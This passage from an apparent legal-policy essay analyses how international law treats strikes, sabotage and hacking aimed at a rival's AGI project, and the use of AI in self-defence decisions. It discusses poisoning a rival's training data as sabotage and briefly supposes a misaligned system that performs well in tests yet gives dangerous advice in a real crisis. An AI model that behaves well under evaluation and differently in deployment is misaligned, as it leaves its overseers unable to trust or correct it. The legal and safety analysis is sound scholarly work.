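Raising the confidence from 70% to 99%, or shortening the deadline from four months to four days, would not change the first three results. A shorter deadline would leave less time for alternatives, but the rival would still only be finishing a machine. Evidence that the rival's government had decided to disarm the country considering the strike once the system worked would matter much more. The last-window test might then allow a strike before the system was finished, if every other means of preventing the attack had failed. The *Caroline* test probably would not allow one until the attack was much closer.

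Shany and Cohen report that even Schmitt, who had been open to seeing the June 2025 strikes as lawful anticipatory self-defence, found no similar justification before the 2026 war. A strike on a dangerous programme does not automatically pass a last-window test, even when the target has repeatedly threatened the attacker's ally. The case for striking an AI project is weaker still if its government has threatened nobody.

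### Whether superintelligence justifies a looser test

The best argument for loosening the imminence requirement is that a state might otherwise have a right of self-defence that it could never use. The US State Department made this argument about nuclear weapons in a footnote, writing that the "last effective opportunity" to defend civilians from a hostile regime's nuclear attack would come before the regime had the weapon and the means to deliver it. Waiting until a missile is ready on its launcher would make self-defence futile. The department also pointed out that states often develop such weapons in secret, so the victim may get no second warning.

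The argument is in one respect stronger for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons. A country whose enemy acquires nuclear weapons can still deter an attack if it has its own or a nuclear-armed ally, but a superintelligent system might disable that deterrent. If that is realistic, a rule that makes the victim wait until the attack is under way protects only the attacker. Shany and Cohen argue that when the Security Council fails for years to deal with a grave threat, states able to act alone will be tempted to do so, and the law loses authority if it offers them no workable alternative.

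But the argument assumes that a state would have no later chance to defend itself, which is disputed. If Fearon is right that a large and well-hidden nuclear arsenal would survive AGI, its owner would still have that chance. Countries with small arsenals or none have more reason to fear losing it, but they are also the least able to bomb a great power's data centres and survive the response. The looser rule would therefore mostly benefit states that need it less.

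Allowing such strikes would also give the rival a reason to strike first. If the law allowed the president in the scenario to bomb the rival's data centres, and the rival learned that the bombers were being prepared, it would have evidence of an armed attack within days. That evidence would be far better than a forecast about software. The rival could then meet even the *Caroline* test, unless the planned raid was itself lawful, since, as Khachatryan notes, there is no right to defend against an act of self-defence.

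The problem becomes worse if both countries are developing superintelligence and their intelligence services produce the same 70% forecast about each other. Under the looser rule, either country could lawfully attack, and the other would have no right to resist. Neither would be the aggressor in law, and whichever government acted first would gain an advantage. The rule would therefore add to the pressure to attack that a coming shift in power already creates. Because each forecast has a 30% chance of being wrong, the countries could go to war when neither was about to finish its system.

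In *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (Center for International Policy, 2026), Khachatryan objects more broadly that attacking a state over capabilities it might develop "has no limiting principle". Any powerful country could use the same justification to attack any neighbour whose future capabilities worried it. AI would make this easier, because almost every advanced economy is developing AI systems with some military use.

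A narrower change would avoid much of this. The law could drop the requirement that an attack be close in time but still require that the enemy has decided to attack, which is roughly Schmitt's version of the last window. Governments could still abuse this rule by exaggerating secret intelligence, and it would not help a state whose rival hid its plans well. But two countries would not both gain a right to attack just because they were building powerful systems. A government with proof that its rival planned to disarm it could strike before the rival's system was finished if nothing else would stop the plan, but a forecast of the finishing date would never be enough.

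## How the law classes sabotage, hacking and strikes on data centres

A state that is legally barred from bombing a rival's AGI project might still steal the model, corrupt its data or crash the computers, and hope that none of this counts as force. Whether it could do so lawfully depends mainly on the ban on intervention and on a rule protecting sovereignty that not every government accepts. States formed their views on both with elections, banks and power grids in mind, so applying them to an AGI project means reasoning by analogy.

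### Whether hacking violates sovereignty

Sovereignty includes a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. Government agents who secretly enter another country and set fire to a data centre plainly violate its sovereignty, but states disagree about whether hackers can do so from abroad.

The Government of the Netherlands regards respect for sovereignty as an obligation in its own right. It points to the Nicaragua case, in which the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached this obligation, partly by flying over Nicaragua without permission. According to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reflects its experts' unanimous agreement with this view. The manual is an influential but non-binding study of international law and cyber operations. The UK government accepts sovereignty as a general principle but thinks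 it too unclear to prohibit any hacking that the ban on intervention does not already cover.

Visek (2024), then the US State Department's acting legal adviser, noted in *International Law and Cyberspace* that Britain was the only state to have said this. Visek added that the United States was still studying when a cyber operation would violate sovereignty.

Most governments that accept the rule apply it only to hacking that does some harm. Germany excludes negligible physical effects and minor loss of function. Canada would consider how far an operation disrupted the economy, essential services or the work of government. Costa Rica sets a lower threshold and would count an operation that stopped a database from working as intended. The African Union's 55 members go furthest, holding that a state acts unlawfully whenever it accesses computer infrastructure in another state without authorisation.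 Governments could therefore disagree about whether an intrusion was legal even if they accepted the same facts.

### The two-part test for intervention

The ban on intervention is much less controversial. Under the Nicaragua judgment, a state breaches it only if it coerces another state on a matter which that state may decide freely. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarises a survey of NATO members' positions, reports that their usual example of a breach is hacking an election.

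AI policy fits the second part of the test fairly easily. No treaty restricts AGI research as such, so a state is free to fund it, ban it or leave it to companies. A private commercial project fits less clearly than a government programme, because the government may have made no decision about it. If states agreed by treaty to limit such research, a party that broke the limits could no longer claim that the matter was entirely its own to decide.

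Coercion is harder to establish. If one state announces that it will keep crashing another's training runs until the other admits inspectors, it is trying to force a change of policy, which is close to the textbook case of coercion. But if it secretly corrupts the data and the other side's engineers blame themselves, the victim does not know that anyone is pressuring it, so it is hard to say that it was coerced. Some lawyers would still call this coercion, because the saboteur has taken away the victim's control over something it was entitled to decide.

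MAIM's policy of deterrence by sabotage can work only if a rival expects the sabotage and knows how to avoid it. But if a government attaches a public demand to its sabotage, the sabotage becomes much easier to class as intervention.

### What the victim may do in reply

A victim state may always respond with retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats. If another state has broken international law, the victim may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. ComplexDiscovery notes that a countermeasure need not be the same kind of act as the violation. If a rival hacked its laboratories, a country might suspend an aviation agreement or disable the servers the hackers used.

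The rules on countermeasures are usually taken from articles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Countermeasures must aim to make the wrongdoing state stop and repair the harm, not to punish that state. They must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The victim state must normally ask the wrongdoer to comply first, though it may act at once if its rights are in urgent danger.

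Countermeasures also may not involve the threat or use of force. Each government decides for itself, at least at first, whether another has wronged it. If countermeasures could include force, a government could treat any alleged breach of a trade agreement as a reason for war, and Article 51's limits on self-defence would mean very little.

A state can't justify sabotaging an AGI project as a countermeasure unless its rival has already broken international law, and building AGI doesn't break it. American officials might point to China's alleged theft of American technology. But as long as the United States declines to say that remote spying is illegal under international law, it can't easily use Chinese spying to justify a countermeasure. Countermeasures must also be reversible as far as possible, and it would be hard to describe permanently ruining a project that way.

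The law is unsettled on whether allies may take countermeasures on behalf of a victim too weak to act alone. Estonia argued in 2019 that they should be able to, and *States' Discourse on Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Delerue, 2025) describes the renewed interest that followed.

A state can plead necessity even if the other state has done nothing wrong. Under the Commission's articles, necessity can excuse an illegal act if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Necessity is therefore the most promising excuse for a government that sabotages a reckless AI project because it fears a loss of control. It could excuse a breach of sovereignty, but most lawyers think it cannot excuse a use of force.

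States rarely meet these conditions. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that environmental dangers justified abandoning its part of a dam project on the Danube. The Court accepted that the environment could be an essential interest and that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain to come. But it found the dangers too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with them. Forecasts of what a superintelligence would do are much less certain than forecasts of water quality. The articles also deny the plea to a state that contributed to the situation, and neither the United States nor China could easily show that it had played no part in the AI race.

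### From stolen weights to a missile strike

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Copying them is espionage, which international law does not generally ban. The African Union would still consider the theft unlawful, but the United States probably would not. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents made a political promise that their governments would not steal trade secrets online to help their companies, but it did not clearly cover theft for military purposes.

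Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model performs worse or makes particular mistakes. It does more than copy information, and would very probably violate sovereignty under Costa Rica's test. Crashing a training run may do less lasting harm, because engineers can restart from a saved copy. Losing an afternoon's work would fall below most thresholds, but months of repeated crashes might cause the kind of economic disruption that Canada would consider.

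Physical damage makes a large legal difference. CCDCOE's *Use of force* reports an emerging consensus that a cyber operation is a use of force if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, physical damage, injury or death. Malicious software that disables a data centre's cooling and safety systems and burns out thousands of chips could therefore qualify. A worked case in the Cyber Policy Portal, an online collection of states' cyber policies, similarly treats the destruction of military servers that take months to replace as a possible use of force.

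The best precedent is the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, in which software also made machines destroy themselves. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, and some of the Tallinn Manual experts thought it serious enough to be an armed attack. But according to the Lieber Institute summary of Corn and Jensen's chapter on AI sabotage, no state has called it even a use of force. Iran may have kept quiet for other reasons, such as to avoid revealing the damage or explaining why it had not retaliated, so its silence is weak evidence that the operation was lawful. Under the positions that many governments have published since, a similar attack would very probably count as a use of force.

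The law is less clear on when burnt-out chips would amount to an armed attack. Finland requires death, injury or substantial material damage, and the loss of billions of dollars' worth of chips could meet that test. France excludes attacks whose effects are limited or reversible.

The United States, unlike most of its allies, does not distinguish a use of force from an armed attack. It could therefore claim a right to respond with necessary and proportionate force if chips in Virginia were destroyed. By the same reasoning, China could claim that right if the United States sabotaged Chinese data centres.

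The seriousness of a power cut to a data centre depends on what else loses power. If hackers interrupt the supply to one data centre for an hour, backup generators may prevent any harm. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a state's intelligence services break into another country's grid through a supplier and cause prolonged blackouts. Ireland says that significantly impairing critical infrastructure may be a use of force even without physical damage. A blackout that killed many hospital patients could well be an armed attack. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) also points to a non-binding UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public.

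A missile strike on a large data centre is a use of force and nearly always an armed attack. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack. A state that suffers an armed attack may use force, but only to defend itself. If the attacker has fired one missile and clearly has no plans to fire another, bombing the attacker a month later would be an unlawful reprisal.

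The table gives the most likely legal classification of each act when one state carries it out against another in peacetime. In the table, "sovereignty" means the rule as most states describe it.

| Act | Breach of sovereignty | Prohibited intervention | Use of force | Armed attack | Strongest lawful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Disputed | Normally no | No | No | Retorsion, or countermeasures if the theft was illegal |
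| Poisoning training data | Yes, if the harm is serious | If coercive | Probably not | No | Countermeasures, if it broke a rule |
| Crashing a training run | Yes, if the disruption is serious | If coercive | Probably not | No | Countermeasures, if it broke a rule |
| Destroying chips or cooling by hacking | Yes | If coercive | Very probably | Depends on scale | Countermeasures, or self-defence if it was an armed attack |
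| Cutting power by hacking | Yes, unless trivial | If coercive | Yes, if it causes serious physical harm; disputed otherwise | Only if the effects are very grave | Countermeasures, or self-defence if it was an armed attack |
| Missile strike | Yes | If coercive | Yes | Nearly always | Necessary and proportionate force |

Countermeasures and self-defence also require the victim to establish that a state was responsible.

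### Whether precise sabotage could break no rule

Corn and Jensen argue that a state could use carefully designed cyber tools to hinder China's AI programme without crossing any legal threshold. They think data poisoning is unlikely to be a use of force and is a prohibited intervention only in some circumstances. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage illegal in itself, just as there is none against espionage. They do not recommend sabotage, but they conclude that international law would not rule it out.

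They support this with a long history of peacetime sabotage. In 1916 German agents in New York harbour blew up American munitions meant for the Allies, and in the early 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union acquire doctored software. These cases show that states sabotage one another, but not that they accept it as lawful, since saboteurs usually keep quiet or deny what they did.

Governments are becoming more open about hacking, however. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* describes an American commitment to defeat adversaries before they breach the country's networks. As the United States conducts such operations more openly, it will have more trouble calling similar ones against American AI companies illegal.

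Corn and Jensen's argument is weakest on sovereignty. If sovereignty is a binding rule, sabotage can comply with it only by doing so little harm that it would hardly be worth carrying out. Opinion among states has also moved against them since they wrote in 2023. According to ComplexDiscovery, 27 of NATO's 32 members had taken a position by early 2026, individually or through the European Union, and most allies treated sovereignty as a binding rule.

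They are more cautious about intervention. They say that corrupting data may be coercive if the United States intends to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Keeping China from developing advanced AI fits that description well. Delaying one weapons project by a few months would be easier to defend but would do little to stop a rival from reaching AGI.

The paper is more persuasive on force, even in an extreme case. Suppose a company has spent $5 billion training a model. A foreign intelligence service corrupts the data and all the saved copies, so the model is worthless and the company has to start again. Every chip still works and nobody is hurt.

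The size of the loss does not determine whether an operation is a use of force, because trade embargoes can cost far more and are not force. In its published position, Israel counts operations that are expected to cause physical damage, injury or death, such as hacking a railway to make two trains collide, and leaves open whether others might qualify. Italy calls it controversial to count operations that only stop something from working, though it sees an argument for doing so now that societies depend so heavily on computers. Ireland's test concerns critical infrastructure. Latitude Media reports that President Trump signed an order in July 2025 declaring data centres critical national security infrastructure, but in this example the data centre still works, and no hospital or bank yet depends on the model.

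France comes closest to calling such an operation force. It would consider who carried it out, how deep the intrusion went, what effects the attacker intended and what kind of target it chose. One of its examples is breaking into military systems to weaken French defences, so it could reasonably class the sabotage of an army's AGI project as force. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* summarises similar factors proposed by Michael Schmitt, which conflict in this case. The loss might affect critical national interests, which favours calling the sabotage force, but its consequences would emerge slowly, leaving more time for a peaceful settlement.

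Ruining a commercial model is therefore probably not a use of force at present. Ruining a military model might be a use of force, but probably not an armed attack. Oddly, this means that destroying $5 billion of work may be a lesser wrong than burning out $50 million of chips.

There are good reasons to accept that. Physical damage is easier to verify than the lost value of an unfinished model, which its owner could exaggerate. In the University of Virginia's *Big Data and War*, a legal scholar proposes that states should not use force in response to attacks on data unless the attacks directly harm people or property. Under this norm, the company's government could respond only by non-forcible means, but a corrupted file would be less likely to start a war.

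### Who the victim is when the data centre is abroad

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres like these. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage, power interruptions and water damage from fire-suppression systems. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the sites supported enemy military and intelligence activities.

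Hickey and colleagues report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. One reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards, according to SMEX, a digital rights organisation. Iranian news agencies later listed dozens of other sites in the region as suitable targets, including American companies' data centres.

In law, a data centre's location matters most. A drone that hits a data centre in the Emirates violates Emirati territory, whoever owns the building, so the Emirates is the victim of the use of force and, if the strike is grave enough, of an armed attack. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* finds that the bombardment started an armed conflict between Iran and each of the two host countries, but it does not discuss whether Iran had a right to use force.

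American ownership of a data centre does not by itself make the United States a victim of an attack on it. In the oil platforms case, the United States complained of attacks on several ships, including the *Texaco Caribbean*. The International Court of Justice held that, whoever owned the ship, it was not flying an American flag, so an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. Data centres have no flag state, but the same reasoning suggests that private ownership alone does not make an attack on a data centre an attack on the owner's country.

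The United States would have a stronger claim if the strike hit its forces or a government facility, such as military servers on an American base. The death of American staff would also strengthen its claim, since the United States has claimed a right to protect its citizens abroad, though many states dispute that right. If hackers attacked servers in a Gulf state and machinery in Texas exploded as a result, both countries would be victims, because each would have suffered physical harm on its own territory.

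Otherwise the United States could use force only in collective self-defence, and the host would have to ask for help. A Gulf government might well prefer a ceasefire to a war over an American company's data centre. Brookings warns that foreign sites could give host governments leverage over American decisions and draw the United States into new commitments to defend them. The host's ability to withhold a request for help gives it further leverage.

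A host country can also stop a project without using force. It might order an American company to shut down a training run, perhaps at China's request. The company could sue under its contract or an investment treaty. Hickey and colleagues explain that such treaties often require the host country to take due care to protect foreign investments, but exceptions for national security may defeat the claim.

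Location matters just as much for a state that wants to attack. If a Chinese company trained its models in Malaysia, an American missile strike there would be an attack on Malaysia, even if the Malaysian government knew nothing about the project. UNIDIR warns that an army's cloud services may run in neutral countries, so its enemy could feel compelled to strike far from the fighting. The United States can avoid some of this danger. Brookings notes that location matters much less for training models than for answering users' queries, which works best near the users, so companies could keep frontier training at home and use foreign sites for ordinary services.

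### When a data centre is a lawful target in war

Once a war has begun, humanitarian law governs what either side may attack, regardless of who started it. An attacker may target only military objectives. A building qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on "the specific facility, at the specific moment".

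Whether a data centre is a military objective depends on its present and expected future use. One that processes intelligence or runs targeting software for an army qualifies. According to Just Security, a contract between its owner and the army is not enough, because the building itself must serve the military. It is also not enough that engineers once trained a military model there, if the armed forces no longer use the site and have no plans to.

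A site that is still training an AGI is a harder case. If the armed forces have ordered the system and plan to use it in the war, destroying the site would probably offer a definite advantage. But a general fear that a commercial model might one day help the enemy win is not enough, since the attacker may not rely on a potential advantage.

The attacker must also find out what a building is used for before striking it and, on the prevailing view, must treat it as civilian if in doubt. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role" the sites played in supporting enemy operations. An army may not bomb a building to learn whether it is a lawful target, so the attack was unlawful if that was really its purpose.

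*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) concludes that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes and that attacks on data centres are generally prohibited. Just Security is rightly more careful, because there is no public information about whether any army used those sites. It doubts, though, that the United States kept sensitive data there, since American rules generally require contractors to store military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises.

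Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. If the military use is important enough, the whole building becomes a military objective. Even then, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and states disagree about what to count as civilian harm. If an army uses one server in twenty, the United States and Israel hold that the attacker need not count damage to the other nineteen, because they are part of the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count it. Moffet and Travers go further and argue that a physical attack on such a building may be indiscriminate, because a bomb can't hit only the military servers.

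On either view, the attacker has to consider foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere, for example if hospitals lose services they need to treat patients. Inconvenience, such as losing access to a banking app for a day, doesn't count. The attacker may struggle to predict which will result, because cloud companies seldom reveal what runs in a particular building.

Governments must also take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attack. Moffet and Travers want them to put military and civilian computing in separate buildings, as South Korea has done with its defence data centre. Hickey and colleagues say this may not yet be feasible for many companies, particularly where the armed forces buy the same commercial service as everyone else. An AGI that served both the public and the army from the same servers would leave its civilian users exposed to attacks on those servers.

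## When AI advises or decides on self-defence

A government that thinks it is under attack may have only minutes to decide how to respond. Armed forces have reason to use AI because it can compare satellite pictures, radar tracks and intercepted messages far faster than people can. Decision-support systems give leaders warnings, forecasts or options and leave the choice to them, while automated defence systems respond with force on their own.

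Early legal work on military AI dealt mostly with how AI weapons fight and little with how AI might start a war. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, expected algorithms to inform almost every step of a decision to use force. They thought some cyberattacks would be too fast for people to answer, but regarded a computer taking a nation to war as science fiction. Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, found that the US, Russian and Chinese papers for UN talks on autonomous weapons left out the law on starting wars.

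Governments have begun to consider the issue. Erskine and Miller (2026) report in *Computer says, "war"* that 61 states supported a non-binding plan in September 2024 that mentions the UN Charter and the risk that military AI could make conflict more likely. That December, the UN General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Erskine and Miller write about existing AI and exclude AGI. Most of the legal work also concerns systems less capable than AGI, so it applies to AGI only by analogy.

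### From sensor data to launch

Suppose a country's satellites show a rival moving missile launchers out of their shelters, and the country's radar picks up aircraft near the border. An AI system combines these signs with intercepted messages and forecasts an attack within two hours. Somebody has to answer several legal questions before the country fires at the rival.

| Step | What AI might do | What somebody must judge |
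|---|---|---|
| Detection | Combine data from satellites, radar and intercepted messages | Whether the signs are genuine and which state is behind them |
| Forecast | Estimate the chance and timing of an attack | Whether an armed attack has begun or, on the wider view of the law, is imminent |
| Options | Compare talks, warnings, network defences and strikes | Necessity: whether anything short of force would work |
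| Response | Propose targets and weapons, and estimate the damage | Proportionality: whether the plan uses more force than the defence requires |
| Launch | Pass on the order, or fire | Whether new information has changed any of the answers |
| Fighting | Track the results | Whether the country still needs to use force |

If the system only advises, leaders can answer these questions using the facts available at the time. If it fires on its own, engineers and officers have to answer them in advance, possibly years before a crisis, when they decide what the system will treat as an attack and how much force it may use in response.

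Automation is easiest to justify when it only stops incoming weapons. Israel's Iron Dome already automates parts of rocket defence, such as analysing threats and timing interceptions. A mistake by such a system may waste an interceptor, but a mistake by one that also fires at the rocket's apparent launch site could start a war.

### Whether AI can judge necessity and proportionality

Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, finds that AI could help a state judge whether using force in self-defence is necessary and proportionate, but doubts that it could make these judgements itself. A state can meet the necessity requirement without first trying every peaceful measure if it has good reason to expect that those measures would fail. AI could help it assess this by simulating how an enemy would respond to sanctions or an ultimatum. It could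 also estimate whether an attack that has stopped is likely to resume, much as software in some American courts estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. To help with proportionality, it could identify the targets whose loss would end the attack soonest and forecast civilian deaths and environmental damage.

Roscini mainly doubts that anyone can turn ideas such as "reasonable" and "excessive" into computer code. Code can check a speed limit because it is a number, but whether a diplomatic offer is a reasonable alternative to force depends on who made it and what happened last time. Deeks and colleagues had similarly objected that programmers would have to reduce disputed legal concepts to simple decision trees.

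This objection is weaker than it was in 2018, because lawyers no longer have to write the law out as code. A modern language model can process the text of the Nicaragua judgment and generate arguments for either side of a case, though a well-argued answer may still be wrong. A computer can easily compare how much force each side has used, but Roscini and most other scholars judge proportionality by what is needed to end the attack, which is harder to calculate. A state would probably build its own view of the law into its system. Deeks and colleagues point out that a government reluctant to use force would train its system differently from a government that reads the Charter more permissively.

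AI systems also have little evidence to learn from, because few armed attacks have occurred since 1945 and their circumstances differ so much that one may be of little help in predicting the next. Iraq massed troops near Kuwait in 1990 and invaded, but when it massed them there again in 1994, it withdrew them. A forecast based on troop movements would have had trouble telling these cases apart, because they differed largely in what Iraq's leaders intended and how other countries reacted.

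Roscini concludes that if AI is allowed to make the decision, a person must be able to interrupt it. That person might discover an error, see that a peaceful solution has become possible, or learn that the Security Council has taken effective action, which suspends the right of self-defence. This safeguard works for a campaign that lasts days, but it is much less useful if the whole response is a volley of missiles that lands in ten minutes. For fast responses, Roscini's alternative is safer. AI only advises, and governments limit the speed of the process so that people have time to think.

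### How often an alarm would be false

When attacks are rare, a warning system with a low error rate can still be wrong nearly every time it sounds the alarm. Suppose a system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days, and that attacks come on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over a million days, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and give false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 quiet days. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, would be real.

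| How often real attacks come | False alarms on quiet days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 0.0011% | 90% |
| 1 day in 100 | 1% | 50% |

For nine in ten peacetime alarms to be real, the system could give no more than about one false alarm every 250 years. Nobody could confirm that rate from experience, so a government would have to trust simulations.

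An alarm deserves more weight in a severe crisis. If attacks came on one day in 100, half of the original system's alarms would be real. But the false-alarm rate would probably rise too, because frightened countries move their forces to protect them, which can look like preparing to attack.

A second warning system would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Both would give a false alarm on the same quiet day only 0.01% of the time, and both would detect about 98% of attacks, so about half of their joint alarms would be real. Two models that learned from the same data or rely on the same satellite will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of an attack.

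A 1% chance that missiles are coming is a good reason to take precautions. Leaders could go to a shelter, disperse aircraft, prepare interceptors and telephone the rival, and none of these steps would do much harm if the alarm was false. But a government that answered every such alarm by bombing its rival would, in 99 cases out of 100, be attacking a country that had launched nothing, and no version of the imminence test allows that.

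When a system gives a percentage chance of attack, leaders also need to know what that figure means. It might already account for how rare attacks are, or it might only measure how closely the day's data resemble past attacks. Roscini agrees with Deeks and colleagues that it is not enough for a system to state that an attack is 90% likely, and that it must at least show the basis for that estimate.

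### Deference and speed

Keeping a person in charge is less of a safeguard if that person usually does what the computer recommends. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Erskine and Miller think it will be stronger with AI that writes like a person, because leaders may imagine that it has weighed the question as a conscientious adviser would. They argue that language models only predict likely text and don't understand it or seek the truth. That claim is hard to reconcile with AI that finds flaws in cryptography that experts had trusted. But deferring to AI is dangerous even if the claim is wrong, because people get less practice at noticing a system's mistakes when it makes fewer of them.

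Governments have made their strongest promises of human control about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain it in 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on it in November 2024. Erskine and Miller welcome these promises but doubt that they are enough. An American president could keep sole authority to launch and still just approve a recommendation that nobody present can check.

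The president might also receive conflicting recommendations. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often cooperate badly and may each use their own AI. If officials combine the results into one assessment, they may hide a disagreement that the president ought to know about. Agreement between systems can also mislead, because one system's output may be another's input. Deeks and colleagues warn that a small bias can grow as it passes from one system to the next. For example, if one model overcounts aircraft at a border, a second may raise its estimate of the chance of an attack, and a third may recommend a larger strike.

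Two Cold War incidents give some support to keeping people involved. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm. Leys describes an even closer call aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. The crew had not heard from Moscow for two days, the temperature on board had reached 45°C, and the officers had authority to use a nuclear torpedo. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent because he did not believe the Americans were attacking.

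But B-59's commander had been ready to fire, and only one man's refusal prevented the launch. A machine would not have been hot, exhausted or afraid. The philosopher Karina Vold, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, thinks AI could help commanders by offsetting fatigue and narrowing a confusing range of options. AI would be most useful in this role if it gave an officer reasons to doubt an alarm as well as to believe it.

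Cyberattacks are the hardest case for human control, because much of the damage may happen before anyone can read a warning. Deeks and colleagues accept that a computer may have to respond alone, but they want it to alert a person, do only the minimum needed to halt the attack, and leave any wider counter-attack to political and military leaders. This is sensible even for a very capable system, because an attacker might route its operation through a third country's hospitals or power stations to trick the victim into striking them. If the counter-attack were automatic, nobody would have a chance to spot the trick.

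### Mistaken self-defence

Lawyers have not settled whether a state breaks the law if it uses force because of an honest mistake. On a strict reading of Article 51, a state that fires when there is no attack has acted illegally, however careful it was. On a more forgiving reading, the state is excused if its mistake was honest and reasonable. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make a state legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. Roscini cites the Oil Platforms judgment against this view, because in it the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective".

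The special issue that Erskine and Miller introduce applies the question to AI, using three scenarios about armed underwater drones. In one, a country tests its drones in the usual way and sends them to guard its coast, but the system is flawed. When two foreign warships pass peacefully through the country's waters, as the law of the sea allows, the drones misclassify this as the start of an attack and sink both ships.

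In another scenario, a hostile state has poisoned the drones' training data. The drones mistake a third country's cruise ship, with 1,000 passengers aboard, for a warship about to attack, and fire missiles at it and at a naval base in that country. The owner is probably responsible if the poisoning happened before it tested the drones, because proper tests should have revealed it. The owner has a better excuse if the poisoning happened afterwards, despite good security. The hostile state has intervened unlawfully in the owner's affairs, and if it could foresee the missile strikes, there is a good argument that it is responsible for an unlawful use of force against the third country.

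In the last scenario, one country's drones approach another's and probe them with sonar. The second group jams the signal. The first group treats jamming as hostile and fires warning shots. The second group, built to defend itself against anything that shoots in its direction, sinks the first. Both groups follow their programming, and no person on either side has decided to fight. A human captain might have recognised the warning shots as a signal to keep away.

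Under the proposed standard for all three cases, a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. Good faith depends on what its leaders honestly believed, and objective reasonableness depends on whether a careful state with the same information would have acted as it did. The state should have to show that it met the standard. It would need at least to have used good training data, tested the system in realistic conditions and reviewed whether the weapon can operate lawfully. The proposal also calls for friendly hackers to attack the system, for trials against rival AI, and for very high confidence in the system's performance before deployment. If governments think these checks go beyond what reasonableness requires, they should adopt a stricter standard of "abundance of caution".

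With the extra checks, the owner of the flawed drones would probably fail the test. Both owners in the clash would probably fail too, since anyone who deploys armed drones today should expect them to encounter other armed drones. The standard is tentative because states have said very little about it. It also does not settle who is responsible for a system that acts against its owner's instructions, which is a question of attribution.

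A clear standard could help prevent war even if no case reached a court. The country whose cruise ship was hit would have to ask whether it needed to strike back, and would have less reason to if the drones' owner contacted it at once, shut down the drones and shared the evidence of poisoning. Governments could agree on such steps in advance. However, they may be reluctant to let foreign investigators inspect a weapon's software, and the country that was attacked would have to trust the explanation at the height of the crisis.

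### When nobody can check the reasoning

An AGI might reach a conclusion that its owners can neither follow nor refute. People often reasonably trust experts whose work they can't check. A patient can trust a surgeon, for example, because surgeons have a record of past operations and other surgeons can review what they did. A system that forecasts surprise attacks would have almost no record of real cases. Good results in war games would be some evidence of its ability, but a misaligned system might do well in tests and still give dangerous advice in a real crisis.

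Deeks and colleagues suggest that the system should reveal the information behind its estimate, such as pictures of troop movements. This is more useful than asking it only to explain its reasoning, because a persuasive explanation may not reflect how it reached the estimate. If the system cites an intercepted order to attack, people less clever than the system can still check who intercepted the order, whether it is a forgery and whether another source supports it.

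A reasonable government might treat an unexplained AI warning as enough to justify reversible protective steps, but require evidence checked by people before it attacks. A correct warning might rest on thousands of faint signals that mean nothing to a human analyst, and the government would then lose the advantage of striking first. It could still raise its defences, and if it had a secure second-strike capability, it could wait for proof without losing its ability to retaliate.

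AI may also make it harder for a state to justify ignoring a warning. A state has to judge necessity on the information reasonably available to it, and Roscini notes that AI could raise this standard by making more information available. If leaders bombed a rival without consulting a well-tested system that had found a peaceful way out, their claim to have acted reasonably would be weak. But a government can't meet an objective standard just by following an AI's advice. Deeks and colleagues doubt that other states would accept "We went to war because the computer told us to" as a justification.

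### Acting on a forecast years ahead

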